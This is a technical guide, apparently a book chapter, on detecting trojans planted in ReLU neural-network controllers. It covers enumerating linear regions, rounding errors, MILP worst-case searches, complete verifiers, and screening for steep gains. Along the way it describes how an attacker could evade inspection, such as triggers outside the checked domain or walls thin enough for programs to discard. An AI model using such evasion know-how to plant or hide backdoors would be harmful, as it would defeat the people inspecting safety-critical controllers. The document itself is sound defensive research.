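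A trigger set itself is unlikely to be this thin. If it covers 0.5% of each axis in a box from −1 to 1, a ball of radius 0.005 fits inside it. But the walls around it, where the action changes from normal to planted, can be much thinner. If the action changes by 2 units across a wall 10⁻⁶ wide, the gain there is at least 2 million, which would stand out in any list. However, the largest ball that fits in the wall has a radius of 5 × 10⁻⁷, so a program with a cutoff of 10⁻⁶ discards the wall.

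If the program discards every wall of the trigger set, it also misses everything inside, because a neighbour search can only enter the set through its walls. The list could therefore omit the steepest trojans, which should be the easiest to recognise. Such walls are realistic even in single-precision arithmetic, where neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart.

Hyperlyve is less vulnerable because it starts a new search in every parent. If the first layer's boundaries run along the sides of the trigger set, the inside is its own parent and the program finds it directly. But a thin cell that stretches across a parent can still keep the search from reaching anything on the cell's far side.

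The safest solution is to let the search pass through thin cells, even if it marks them as doubtful. The inspector should also rescale the inputs to similar ranges before the search. If one measurement varies by only 0.001 in its original units, no region can have a radius above 0.0005, and a cutoff that seems small for the other measurements may be much too large for this one.

### Rounding errors in published counts

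Rounding can also affect the linear programs used to find facets. A solver treats a condition as satisfied if it is violated by less than a small tolerance, so it may miss a facet that only just sticks out beyond the others.

This seems to have happened in published work. A network with one hidden layer and no coincidences always has the number of regions given by the formula in "Estimating the number of regions before starting". For 16 units and three inputs, that number is 697. Gaines and Bi report an average of 696.8 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.45, which would be the result if four runs found 697 regions and one found 696. For five inputs, they report an average of 6,884.87 instead of 6,885.

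The most likely explanation is that a few runs missed one region each, even though the program loosens conditions to reduce rounding errors. This did not affect Gaines and Bi's conclusions about averages, but one missing region could matter a great deal in a search for a trojan.

Before working on the suspect controller, the inspector can test the program by running it on random one-layer networks with the same number of inputs and comparing the region counts with the formula. The domain must be large enough to contain every point where boundaries meet, or the correct count will be lower than the formula gives.

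### Checking the finished list

No single check finds every kind of error, so it is worth using several:

| Check | What it finds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every facet inside the domain has a listed region on both sides | Gaps of any size | Facets that the program never recorded |
| The volumes add up to the domain's volume | Large gaps and overlaps | Gaps smaller than the error in the volumes |
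| Random states have a listed pattern and the right action | Large gaps and wrong laws | Very small gaps |
| A second run with a smaller cutoff gives the same list | Thin regions, and those behind them | Anything that both runs discard |

The facet check is the most useful for finding trojans. For each facet of each listed region, the program works out the activation pattern on the other side, looks it up in the list, and confirms that the neighbour has the same facet. Facets on the domain's boundary are exempt. If all the others are matched, the listed regions have no boundary except the domain's own, so they must fill the domain. A missing region leaves unmatched facets even if it takes up only a billionth of the domain.

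The 2n average keeps the number of lookups manageable, at roughly 100 million for the Rejoin policy. Hyperlyve never crosses the facets between parents, so the check also compares searches that ran independently. If one core crashed and lost all the regions in its parent, the neighbouring parents would have unmatched facets where they border it.

By Vincent and Schwager's definition, the regions fill the domain and overlap only on their boundaries, so their volumes should add up to the volume of the domain. This check is much weaker for small triggers. The four-input trigger in the first section fills about 6 parts in 10 billion of the box, so the total volume would have to be correct to about ten digits to show that it was missing. The inspector should compute each volume from all the conditions on the units, not just the stored facets, because a region with a missing facet comes out too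 large and can offset a gap elsewhere in the total. In the six-unit example, the full conditions give a total area of 2, while the square has area 4, so half the square is missing.

For the random check, the inspector runs the network at each random state, looks up the resulting pattern, and compares the network's action with the listed law. In the same example, half of all random states would have a pattern missing from the list. But as the first section showed, the check could easily miss a small trigger even if a million states passed.

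Sampling near the facets is more efficient because any gap must border a listed region. The inspector can take a point in the middle of each facet and test states at several distances on the far side, starting very close to the facet. This also tests whether the program worked out the neighbouring pattern correctly.

If a second run with a smaller cutoff finds more regions, the inspector should keep reducing the cutoff until the list stops changing. The list may never settle if rounding errors keep producing false cells. The inspector can then use exact arithmetic to check which cells are real. Every weight in a stored network is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, so a program can repeat the calculation in fractions without rounding. The fractions get longer with every multiplication, which makes this too slow for millions of regions, but it is practical for the few cells near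 the cutoff and the facets that the solver could barely distinguish. The controller still rounds when it runs, so its actions may differ from the exact laws in the last few digits.

### States outside the domain

A list can pass all these checks and still miss a trigger outside the domain. In Vincent and Schwager's taxiing example, the list doesn't cover states where the aircraft is 6 metres from the centre line or heading 20 degrees off course. Those limits are reasonable for studying normal taxiing, but an attacker could choose one of the excluded states for a trigger.

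The inspector should draw the random test states from the full range of possible sensor readings, not from the program's domain settings. A state outside the domain will then show up as a failed lookup. This also catches unit mistakes, such as giving the program a range in degrees when the network expects radians.

If the sensors' range is too large to decompose, the operator can change the controller's code to clip every measurement to the domain before it reaches the network. The network then never receives an input outside the listed regions. Clipping changes how the controller behaves in extreme states, so the operator has to check that its actions there are still safe.

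## Exact answers about controllers too large to enumerate

When a full list of regions would take too long, an inspector can still get exact answers to narrower questions. The four main options suit different situations:

| Option | What it establishes | What it can miss | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the regions in part of the domain | Every law in that part | Anything outside it | A few places or conditions matter most |
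| List the regions on slices through the domain | Every law the slices cross | Triggers between the slices | The trigger probably restricts only a few inputs |
| Ask an optimiser for the worst case | The largest gain, or the largest difference from a reference law | Planted behaviour that is not extreme by that measure | The controller has tens of units rather than hundreds |
| Ask a verifier to prove a limit | That the limit holds everywhere, or a state that breaks it | Planted behaviour within the limit | There is a limit that any honest controller would respect |

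### Listing part of the domain

The simplest fallback is to enumerate regions over a smaller domain, since enumeration programs accept any polyhedron as the domain. The search can also stop early, because each region already completed is exact.

One choice is the operating envelope, the range of states that the controller meets in normal use. With eight inputs, halving the range of each leaves 1/256 of the domain. If regions are spread evenly, a controller with 1.2 billion regions would have about 5 million in the smaller box, and listing them would take 12 minutes instead of 49 hours. Another choice is the neighbourhood of logged trajectories. The inspector puts the activation pattern of every logged state in the search queue and stops after crossing, say, three facets from each.

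Both choices give exact laws for everyday behaviour but miss a trigger outside normal operation. An attacker has good reason to put it there, because a trigger that normal use sets off would probably show up in testing. A box-shaped envelope does at least include rare combinations of ordinary readings, such as the three velocities in *BAFFLE*, which the neighbourhood of the logs usually leaves out.

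The third choice is to pick boxes where a fault would do the most harm, such as the area around a charger or a doorway, and leave all the other inputs free. The inspector can also pick boxes at random. Listing every region in a random 1% of the domain gives about a 1% chance of covering a small trigger, which is 16 times the chance that a million random samples would hit the four-input trigger in the first section. The inspector should choose the boxes after the supplier delivers the network, so that an attacker cannot design a trigger to avoid them.

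Vincent and Schwager describe a shortcut that needs more care. They wanted to find all the states from which a learned model of an oscillator reaches a target set within ten steps. Their program started from a region containing such states and crossed only into neighbours that also contained them. It explored 2,735 of the model's 33,946 regions and took one minute instead of 16.

This shortcut is valid only if the states form a single connected piece. Vincent and Schwager guaranteed this by checking that the model is continuous and invertible, with a continuous inverse. A controller with more measurements than actions can never pass that check. If an inspector used the shortcut on such a controller to find every state where a robot stops, the search could follow the ordinary stopping region and never reach a separate patch near a charger.

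### Listing the regions on lines and planes

A program can find every boundary along a line by working through the network one layer at a time, as "Estimating the number of regions before starting" explains. The same idea works for planes. The inspector picks a state x₀ and two directions, puts the directions in the columns of a matrix D, and writes each state on the plane as x = x₀ + Dp, where p has two coordinates. The first layer then receives

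W₁x + b₁ = (W₁D)p + (W₁x₀ + b₁)

When the controller's inputs are restricted to a plane, its first layer becomes the first layer of a ReLU network with two inputs, so the usual programs can list its regions. For 128 units, the single-layer estimate is 8,257 regions, however many inputs the controller has. Each region's activation pattern also gives the full gain, including the response to inputs held constant on the plane.

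The weakness of a plane is that it has no thickness. Suppose a trigger restricts k inputs to 0.5% of their ranges and leaves the others free. Even if a plane varies two of those k inputs, it crosses the trigger only if the other k − 2 all happen to have values inside their narrow ranges. The chance of this is 0.005^(k−2) when the inspector fixes them at random:

| Inputs restricted | Random state | Random line | Random plane |
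|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.5% | Certain |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.5% |
| 4 | 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 6 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻¹² | 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

An inspector would need about 120,000 random planes for a 95% chance of hitting a trigger that restricts four inputs. At 6,800 regions a second, checking them would take 40 hours for a controller with 128 units. If the controller has only four inputs, listing all of its roughly 11 million regions would take 27 minutes. Random planes are therefore a poor substitute for enumeration when there are few inputs. They are more useful for examining a suspect state that the inspector has already found, since a plane through that state and two normal ones shows how the action changes between them.

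Larger slices work much better if they are chosen systematically. A slice that varies every input the trigger restricts must cross the trigger, whatever values the other inputs are fixed at. So if an inspector takes a slice for every set of four inputs, varying those four and fixing the rest, at least one slice will cross any trigger of this kind that restricts four or fewer inputs.

There are 70 ways to choose four of eight inputs. For 128 units, the 70 slices would take about 32 hours, compared with seven years for all eight inputs together. There are 680 ways to choose three of 17 inputs, and those slices would take about 10 hours and would cross a trigger like the one in *BAFFLE*. The guarantee fails if the trigger also depends on the fixed inputs, for example if it works only at low speed. Repeating the slices with different fixed values reduces the risk of missing the trigger.

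### Encoding a ReLU unit for an optimiser

An optimiser can search the whole domain for a worst case without listing regions. The usual tool is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which has linear constraints and some variables that must be 0 or 1. Here, each ReLU unit gets one 0-or-1 variable.

Suppose a unit's input z always lies between L and U, where L is negative and U is positive. Let q be the unit's output, and let δ be 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Four constraints make q equal to max(0, z):

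q ≥ 0, q ≥ z, q ≤ Uδ and q ≤ z − L(1 − δ)

If δ = 1, the second and fourth constraints force q = z, and the first requires z ≥ 0. If δ = 0, the first and third force q = 0, and the second requires z ≤ 0.

The bounds L and U follow from the domain. For example, if x and y lie between −1 and 1, then 3x − 2y + 1 lies between −4 and 6. In later layers, the same arithmetic uses the output ranges of earlier units, so the bounds usually become looser with depth. A unit whose bounds are both positive or both negative never switches and needs no δ.

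Tight bounds also reduce rounding problems. If a solver accepts 10⁻⁵ as zero and a unit's upper bound U is 1,000, a unit that counts as off can still output 0.01. The inspector should therefore run the network at any state the solver returns.

A solver typically starts by letting each δ take any value from 0 to 1. This gives an ordinary linear program whose maximum is at least as large as the true one. The solver then fixes one unit as on in one branch and off in another, solves both programs, and continues with other units. It abandons a branch when the branch's maximum is no larger than the value of a solution it has already found, which can rule out millions of activation patterns at once. A solver that stops early still gives valid bounds, for example that the largest gain is between 12 and 40.

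### Finding the largest gain

The gain depends on which units are on, so in this program its entries are variables too. The solver carries the gain through the network layer by layer, keeping a unit's row if the unit is on and replacing it with zeros if it is off. This means multiplying δ by each entry g of the row. If g lies between l and h, linear constraints can express the product p = δg:

lδ ≤ p ≤ hδ and g − h(1 − δ) ≤ p ≤ g − l(1 − δ)

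A controller with 128 units and eight inputs needs up to 1,024 of these products. The solver then maximises the size of the gain. A common measure of that size is the largest sum of absolute values in any row, which is the most any action can change when no input changes by more than 1.

*Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2021) builds on a 2020 result by Jordan and Dimakis, who showed that a MILP can compute this number exactly for a ReLU network in general position, meaning that the units' boundaries have no unusual coincidences.

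If a network is not in general position, the solver can report a gain that no region has. This can happen with the six-unit network in "Computing the control law and boundaries of one region". At the origin, every unit receives exactly zero, so the constraints allow each unit to be either on or off. The solver can turn units 1 to 4 on and the others off, which gives a gain of (−1, 2), with size 3. No region has this pattern, and the size of the network's real gains never exceeds 1. An inspector can catch this kind of false alarm by computing the region from its pattern and checking whether it has any volume.

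### Finding the largest difference from a reference law

Fabiani and Goulart's main use for these programs is to compare a network with the model predictive control (MPC) law it imitates. At the best plan, each limit is either active or has a multiplier of zero. If r is the distance from a limit, λ is its multiplier, and R and M are upper bounds on the two, one 0-or-1 variable σ expresses this choice:

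0 ≤ r ≤ R(1 − σ) and 0 ≤ λ ≤ Mσ

Together with the other optimality conditions, these constraints determine the MPC action at any given state. The ReLU constraints determine the network's action at the same state, and the solver maximises the difference between the two actions. For the clipped law and its slightly misplaced copy in "What explicit model predictive control offers as a reference", the program has four binary variables and the maximum difference is 0.1.

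Fabiani and Goulart tested the method on networks that control two to four masses joined by springs and dampers. These systems have four to eight state variables and up to three actions, each with limits of −1 and 1. They used a laptop and a commercial solver, Gurobi. The unit counts include the outputs:

| Case | Units | Time to list the MPC law | Largest difference | Time to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
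| a | 41 | 122 s (2,235 regions) | 0.002 | 13 s |
| b | 42 | 810 s (9,161 regions) | 0.007 | 225 s |
| c | 73 | Over an hour | 0.283 | 1,179 s |
| d | 62 | Over an hour | 0.009 | 825 s |
| e | 62 | Over an hour | 0.007 | 1,083 s |
| f | 63 | Over an hour | 0.031 | 2,126 s |

The method gave an exact answer in all six cases, including four where listing the reference alone took too long. Fabiani and Goulart conclude that the time depends strongly on the number of actions and only weakly on the number of state variables. Cases a and b support this, since b has a second action but almost the same number of units, and the time rose from 13 to 225 seconds. Cases e and f are less clear because the network in f also has an extra hidden layer. None of these networks has more than 73 units, so the results do not show that the method would finish on a controller with several hundred.

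The solver also returns the state where the largest difference occurs. Fabiani and Goulart suggest adding this state to the training data and retraining the network. An inspector should examine the state first, because retraining may change the evidence without removing a trojan.

They also prove that the system still settles near its target if the largest difference is below a certain threshold. This is a weak test for trojans, because in case a the threshold is 1.52, and a trojan that switched the motor off would change the action by at most 1. The area in which the system is sure to settle also grows with the difference, so a difference near the threshold guarantees little about where the system ends up. The measured difference of 0.002 is much stronger evidence, because it rules out any larger departure from the reference.

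A similar program finds the largest difference in gain. Fabiani and Goulart ran it only near the target, where it took between 0.8 seconds and 23 minutes. They warn that a larger set could take much longer. As in the earlier comparison of two lists, it is better to start with the difference in action.

The reference controller doesn't have to be an MPC law. *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2022) extends the method to systems whose model is uncertain but always a weighted average of several known models. The usual controllers for these systems are also piecewise affine, including one type that solves a small optimisation problem at every step.

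A solver's report of optimality applies only to the program it was given. Fabiani and Goulart (2021) computed the largest gain of each of seven MPC laws in two ways, with a MILP and by listing every region. The MILP was faster for six of them, and took 8 seconds instead of 118 for the law with the most regions. But for one law the MILP gave 16.1 and the list gave 16.6. They attribute the difference to approximations in the listing software, because the solver reported no remaining gap. They may be right, but if a bound such as M were too small, it would also lower the MILP's answer by excluding real states. If two methods disagree, the inspector should compute the gain directly at the state that gave the higher figure.

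### Ranking suspects without a full list

One worst case is rarely enough, because the steepest region in a controller may be harmless. After each answer, the inspector can add a constraint that excludes its activation pattern and solve the program again:

(sum of 1 − δ over the units that were on) + (sum of δ over the units that were off) ≥ 1

In the two-unit controller from the first section, the first answer is the middle region, where the gain is −2 and only the first unit is on. The new constraint, (1 − δ₁) + δ₂ ≥ 1, requires at least one unit to switch, and the next answer has a gain of zero.

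Repeating this lists the regions from largest gain to smallest, so if the hundredth has a gain of size 3.1, no remaining region has a larger one. The same constraint works for differences from a reference, where each answer is the largest difference within one of the network's regions. At 1,000 seconds per answer, listing 100 suspect regions would take about 28 hours.

The wall around a trigger may consist of hundreds of thin regions, which could fill the top of the list. The inspector can exclude a whole box around each suspect to move on to other parts of the domain. The next state must lie beyond at least one side of the box, which requires up to 2n extra 0-or-1 variables for n inputs. The ranking will omit any other suspects inside the box, so it makes sense to enumerate the box separately.

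### Proving a limit with a complete verifier

Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves that a network satisfies a property on a set of inputs or returns an input that violates it. The property might be that a wheel's speed never exceeds 0.5 metres per second. Many verifiers calculate quick bounds on the output and split the problem only where the bounds are too loose. If the bounds show that the speed stays below 0.4 throughout some part of the domain, the verifier can skip splitting that part, even if it contains a million regions.

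A limit on the action is easy to state but may reveal little. If the surrounding code already clips the action, the limit holds with or without a trojan. A trojan that stops a robot also stays within any speed limit. A more useful property specifies what the controller must do in a particular situation, such as keeping the robot moving until it is within 5 cm of the charger. If there is a reference law, the inspector can write it as a ReLU network, subtract it from the controller, and use the verifier to check whether the difference ever exceeds 0.3.

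Verifiers are not always faster than listing the regions first. Yarbrough and colleagues compared Hyperlyve with α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, the top two verifiers in a 2026 international competition. The task was to check stability functions, which must be positive everywhere except at the target and must decrease as the system moves. The verifiers had a graphics processor, which Hyperlyve does not use. The table gives times in seconds for some of the functions that met all the conditions:

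| System | Inputs | Hidden units | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 16 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 48 | 32.7 | 8.4 | 11.7 |
| Two-link robot arm | 4 | 42 | Over an hour | Over an hour | 143.2 |
| Epidemic | 5 | 24 | 139.7 | Over an hour | 3.2 |
| Epidemic | 7 to 10 | 24 | Over an hour | Over an hour | 3.2 to 3.3 |

Enumerating first was faster on every function tested except the Lorenz one, where Vibecheck was fastest. When a function broke the conditions, all three programs usually found the first violation in about two seconds. In the hardest case, a robot arm with a single violating region, Hyperlyve took 13 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 53 minutes, while Vibecheck ran out of time. Hyperlyve can also go on to report every region with a violation, and for one Lorenz function it found 221 such regions in 12 seconds.

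These results probably overstate the advantage of working region by region for an inspector who only wants to check an action limit. The networks had at most 48 hidden units, and the stability conditions combine the network's slope with the system's nonlinear motion. Working region by region helps a great deal with those conditions because the slope is constant in each region. An action limit involves only the network's output, which a verifier can bound much more easily.

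An older comparison, by Vincent and Schwager, tested the network's output alone. It used a region search and two verifiers, Marabou and its predecessor Reluplex, to check one property of four collision-warning networks with 300 units each. In the two networks where the property failed, the region search found a violation in 0.01 seconds, while the verifiers took between 0.7 and 4.3 seconds. In the two where it held, listing the regions took 20 and 32 seconds, Marabou took 40 and 54, and Reluplex took 231 and 366. But the property concerned only aircraft straight ahead and approaching, so the program had to list the regions in only part of the domain.

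Listing the regions first is worth trying when a pilot run predicts a manageable number of them, or when the inspector wants every violation instead of just one. A verifier is the better choice when there are far too many regions to list and the controller seems to stay well within the limit. If neither finishes, the inspector can divide the domain into blocks and record which ones have a proof. A time-out is not evidence of a trojan, but it is not evidence of safety either, since an attacker could choose weights that make the bounds loose.

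## Screening for small regions with unusual gains

Even a short list of regions may have thousands of entries, so an inspector has to decide which to examine first. Small regions with large gains are a good place to start, because a continuous controller cannot act very differently inside a small trigger set without responding steeply somewhere in it.

### Why a small trigger needs a steep gain

Suppose a trojan changes the action by D at the centre of its trigger set, and the change falls to zero at a distance r from the centre. Along a straight line from the centre to a state at that distance, the deviation from the honest action has an average slope of D/r, so at least one affine piece on the line is at least that steep. In that region, the gain differs from the honest controller's gain by at least D/r. If the honest gain never exceeds G, the trojaned controller's gain reaches at least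 D/r − G.

The argument has four premises:

- The controller is continuous, as every ReLU network is.
- The trigger set is small, which makes r small.
- The effect is large, which makes D large.
- The inspector knows roughly which gains are normal.

The minimum gain, D/r, does not depend on the number of inputs. Suppose the inspector rescales every input and the action to run from 0 to 1. A trigger that covers 0.5% of an axis extends only 0.0025 from its centre, so changing the action by half its range takes a gain of at least 0.5/0.0025 = 200, whether the trigger restricts two inputs or six. But the number of random samples needed to hit the trigger rises steeply with each restricted input. Screening is therefore most useful where sampling fails, provided that the inspector can list all the regions.

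The wheeled robot studied by Younesi and colleagues gives more realistic numbers. In the speed-up version of the trojan, the multiplier has to change by 9 within 10 cm of the trigger zone's centre, so its gain must reach at least 0.9 per centimetre. The stopping version needs at least 0.1 per centimetre. In simulation, that version brought the robot to rest 2 cm inside the nearest edge of the zone, so the multiplier probably fell much more steeply than this minimum. Without a trojan, the multiplier would be constant and its gain would be zero, so either version should be easy to spot in a decomposition of the trojan network.

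### A planted bump in the cart controller

The clipped law from "What explicit model predictive control offers as a reference" sets the action to −x/2, limited to the range from −1 to 1. Suppose someone adds a triangular bump of height 1.5 and half-width 0.05 at x = 1. The honest action there is −0.5, which moves the cart towards its target. The bump raises it to 1, which is full speed in the wrong direction. On the domain from −10 to 10, the controller now has six regions:

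| Region | Gain | Offset | Share of domain | Chebyshev radius | Largest change of gain at a boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 to −2 | 0 | 1 | 40% | 4 | 0.5 |
| −2 to 0.95 | −0.5 | 0 | 14.75% | 1.475 | 30 |
| 0.95 to 1 | 29.5 | −28.5 | 0.25% | 0.025 | 60 |
| 1 to 1.05 | −30.5 | 31.5 | 0.25% | 0.025 | 60 |
| 1.05 to 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 4.75% | 0.475 | 30 |
| 2 to 10 | 0 | −1 | 40% | 4 | 0.5 |

Here D/r is 1.5/0.05 = 30, and the two steep gains are exactly 30 above and below the honest gain of −0.5. The regions with these gains together fill 0.5% of the domain. All other gains are 0 or −0.5, so the bump is obvious.

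The offsets of −28.5 and 31.5 are misleadingly large. An offset is the action that a law would give at x = 0 if it extended that far, and a steep law's action changes a lot between its region and x = 0. The same bump centred at x = 0 would have an offset of 1.5 on both sides. Comparing actions inside the region is more informative. In the middle of the first steep region, at x = 0.975, the controller's action is 0.2625 and the honest action is −0.4875, a difference of 0.75, which is half the height of the bump.

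### Flat-topped deviations

A deviation can have a flat top. Suppose the bump rises from zero to 1.5 between x = 0.95 and x = 0.97, stays there until 1.03, and falls back to zero by 1.05. The gains on its two sides are 74.5 and −75.5. On the flat top, the law is −x/2 + 1.5, which has the correct gain of −0.5 but an offset that is wrong by 1.5.

Screening only gains would find the rims but miss the centre, where the cart receives the full planted action. The rims are also thinner than the sides of the triangular bump, and some enumeration programs discard very thin regions. If the program drops the rims but reaches the centre by another route, the centre's wrong offset is the only evidence left. The inspector therefore has to screen offsets as well as gains.

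A trojan that multiplies the action, by contrast, gives even the flat centre of the trigger set an unusual gain. The conventional controller that the robot's network imitates increases the forward speed by 0.2 cm per second for each extra centimetre to the target. Multiplying the wheel speeds by ten raises this gain to 2, and multiplying them by zero reduces it to zero.

### Why one hidden layer cannot produce an isolated bump

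The bump in the cart controller needs only one hidden layer because the controller has only one input. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) uses the shape of the units' boundaries to prove that a network with one hidden layer and two or more inputs cannot produce an isolated bump.

In such a network, each unit's boundary is a flat surface that runs across the whole input space. Crossing it changes the gain by the same amount at every point, because the change depends only on the unit's weights. Suppose the network computes a function that is zero outside a small patch. Any boundary that passes through the patch continues beyond it, so we can choose a point on the boundary outside the patch and away from all the other boundaries. The function is zero on both sides of that point, so the gain does not change there. It therefore does not change anywhere along the boundary, and the unit contributes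 no bend. The same is true of every other unit, which leaves nothing to form the bump. (Units that share a boundary count as one in this argument.)

The difference between two networks with one hidden layer is also a network with one hidden layer. A trojaned controller of this type therefore cannot differ from a clean one only in one small region. The result also covers a trigger that restricts two inputs and leaves the rest free, since fixing the free inputs gives a network with two inputs.

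One hidden layer can produce a steep strip that crosses the whole domain. Two strips add up where they cross, but each carries half of the deviation along its entire length, where random tests are much more likely to find it. Using more strips can make each one fainter, so the result rules out a perfectly isolated trigger but not a nearly isolated one.

For a controller with one hidden layer, the inspector can check for steep strips without listing any regions. Each boundary belongs to a hidden unit, and the change of gain across it is that unit's output weights multiplied by its input weights. A controller with 128 units has at most 128 such changes, and a program can rank them almost instantly.

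A second hidden layer removes the restriction. The first layer can compute |x| and |y|, and one unit in the second can then compute max(0, 1 − |x| − |y|), which is a pyramid surrounded by zeros. *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks* (2026) states that any continuous PWA function of n inputs needs at most log₂(n + 1) hidden layers, rounded up, and cites a recent result that implies two are enough for up to nine inputs. For two inputs on a regular grid, *ReLU Deep Neural Networks from the Hierarchical Basis Perspective* (2021) gives an explicit construction with two hidden layers, each with at most 15 units per grid point. The robot's trojan network has two hidden layers, so it can confine its effect to a square on the floor.

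### Running the screen

The inspector first puts all the gains on one scale by multiplying each entry of K by the range of its input and dividing by the range of its action. A rescaled gain of 1 means that moving the input across its whole range would move the action across its whole range. In the cart example, the input has a range of 20 and the action has a range of 2, so every gain is multiplied by 10. The honest gain becomes −5, and the steep ones become 295 and −305.

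The program then computes several numbers for each region:

| Statistic | How to compute it | What it helps to find |
|---|---|---|
| Gain norm | Add the absolute values in each row of K and take the largest sum | Steep responses |
| Action at the centre | Evaluate the law at the centre of the largest ball inside the region, and compare it with a reference | Wrong offsets |
| Range of the action | Use linear programs to find the largest and smallest action in the region | Steep regions wide enough to matter |
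| Chebyshev radius | Use the linear program for the largest ball | Regions that are narrow in at least one direction |
| Volume | Compute it exactly, or estimate it by sampling | Regions that fill little of the domain |
| Jump | Subtract the neighbour's gain across each facet and take the norm | Abrupt changes of gain |

If there is no reference law, the inspector can extend the law of a large nearby region to the centre of the suspect region and compare the result with the policy's actual action there. In both versions of the bump, the law −x/2 gives −0.5 at x = 1, where the actual action is 1, so the comparison recovers the full deviation of 1.5.

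A region's size alone is a poor guide to whether it is part of a trojan. In a controller with 1.2 billion regions, the average region fills less than a billionth of the domain. A trigger that restricts two of eight inputs to 0.5% of their ranges fills 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ of the domain, about 30,000 times as much. If one region covered the whole trigger, it would rank among the largest. Its radius would be small, but so are the radii of long thin regions, which are common. Volume and radius are therefore more useful for interpreting a steep region than for finding one. Exact volumes also become slow to compute as the number of inputs grows, so it makes sense to compute them only for shortlisted regions.

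The inspector can filter out harmless slivers by checking how much the action changes across each region. A region with a gain of 1,000 and a width of one millionth changes the action by only 0.001. However, many adjacent slivers can add up to a large change, so the inspector should group them before discarding any.

Grouping means joining flagged regions that share a facet. One trigger set usually spans many regions, because boundaries unrelated to the trojan cut through it. Even without these cuts, a deviation isolated in k inputs needs at least k + 1 different gains. The cart's bump has two gains, and a pyramid over a two-input plane needs at least three, since two sloping planes cannot enclose a peak.

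A flat centre has an ordinary gain, so it may not be in the flagged group at first. With two or more inputs, the inspector can find it by starting in a large ordinary region and moving between neighbouring regions without entering any flagged one. Any unflagged region the search cannot reach lies behind a steep wall, and the inspector should examine it with the flagged group. A steep strip across the whole domain would also divide the domain in two, but the part behind the strip would be large.

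We can also check the group of regions as a whole by multiplying each region's departure from the honest gain by the region's volume and adding up the results. An isolated deviation starts and ends at zero, so its slopes must cancel and the total should be zero. For the cart's bump, the total is 30 × 0.05 − 30 × 0.05 = 0. The slopes would not cancel at a steep border between two lasting modes of operation, one of the ordinary features covered in "Telling a trojan from an ordinary feature of training".

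The threshold for flagging a region depends on the normal gains, which the inspector can take from a reference law or from regions that contain logged states. Suppose normal rescaled gains go up to 10 and the inspector flags regions with gains above 50. A deviation of half the action's range will then produce one or more flagged regions if its trigger is narrower than about 1.7% of the range of at least one input. Lowering the threshold catches wider triggers but adds ordinary regions to the shortlist.

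### What a clean result rules out

If the screen finds no steep regions, the same argument sets a minimum size for any trigger. Suppose no rescaled gain in the controller exceeds 5, and the inspector is confident that an honest controller's gains would not exceed 5 either. The difference between the two controllers' actions then has a gain of at most 10. If the actions differ by half the action's range at some state, they must also differ at every state less than 0.05 away, and by at least a quarter of the range at every state within 0.025.

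Random sampling can find a target of this size much more easily. If the trigger restricts four inputs and is not at the edge of the domain, the deviation is at least a quarter of the action's range over 5% of each of those axes. About 480,000 samples give a 95% chance that at least one lands there, compared with 4.8 billion for a trigger that covers 0.5% of each axis. For six restricted inputs, the number falls from 190 trillion to about 190 million. The inspector still needs a reference accurate enough to recognise a deviation of that size.

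This combination does not require a full list, because an optimiser can find the largest gain or an upper bound on it. "Exact answers about controllers too large to enumerate" explains this.

### Evidence from trojaned networks

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of region screening on a trojaned controller. The argument from D/r is mathematically sound, but nobody seems to have measured how often real trojans produce regions that stand out, or how many ordinary regions also stand out. The closest evidence comes from classifiers.

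*Training with More Confidence* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) linked trojans in image classifiers to flat sets in the input space. The paper considers triggers that overwrite certain pixels with fixed values. Inputs with such a trigger lie on a flat set, where those pixels are fixed and the others can have any values. The paper's theorem states that this set is the only trojan region if the attack always succeeds and no other trigger works.

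The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of a trigger. A continuous network cannot meet the definition's second condition exactly, because if it scores the attacker's label highest by some margin at one input, it also scores that label highest at inputs slightly off the flat set. For the same reason, the trigger set in a controller must have some thickness. The theorem is still useful as a guide to the set's likely shape, which is narrow in the restricted inputs and long in all the others.

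Their experiment is more informative. They trained a trojaned image classifier with a method that confines the trojan to chosen units. These units were nearly always on when an input contained the trigger. This did not happen without the trigger or in a clean network. If trojaned controllers behave the same way, fewer boundaries would cross the trigger set, and its regions would be larger than the surrounding ones in the free directions. However, confining the trojan to chosen units may have made the pattern unusually clear.

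Wang and colleagues used this finding to design a defence that works during training. It resets units that are on for almost every input and removes suspicious examples. They report that standard attacks succeeded 54.83 times less often than against undefended networks. The defence requires control of the training, so an inspector who receives a finished controller cannot use it.

Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) used the gains of finished networks directly in a more recent study, *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*. They tested a ReLU classifier that labels network traffic as benign or malicious and has 121 inputs and three hidden layers. They poisoned 1% of the data so that an unusual value of one field, a packet's time-to-live, would make malicious traffic look benign. In a second experiment, the trigger used two fields.

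For each input in their data, they computed the gain of the region it falls in and multiplied each entry by the corresponding input value to get each field's contribution to the decision. They grouped inputs with similar contributions and compared the smaller groups with the largest one. They then removed first-layer weights that the trigger relied on.

| Measure | One-field trigger | Two-field trigger |
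|---|---|---|
| Triggered inputs in the separate group | 3,233 | 3,143 |
| Triggered inputs left in the main group | 3 | 430 |
| Malicious traffic recognised without the trigger | 91.34% | 90.91% |
| Malicious traffic recognised with the trigger | 5.19% | 0.00% |
| The same, after removing the weights | 90.91% | 90.48% |

These results support the idea that a trojan can produce unusual gains. The share of triggered inputs left in the main group rose from 0.1% to 12% when the trigger had more inputs, which suggests that such triggers are harder to separate. Høyheim and colleagues make a similar point but warn that it may be specific to their single, synthetic dataset.

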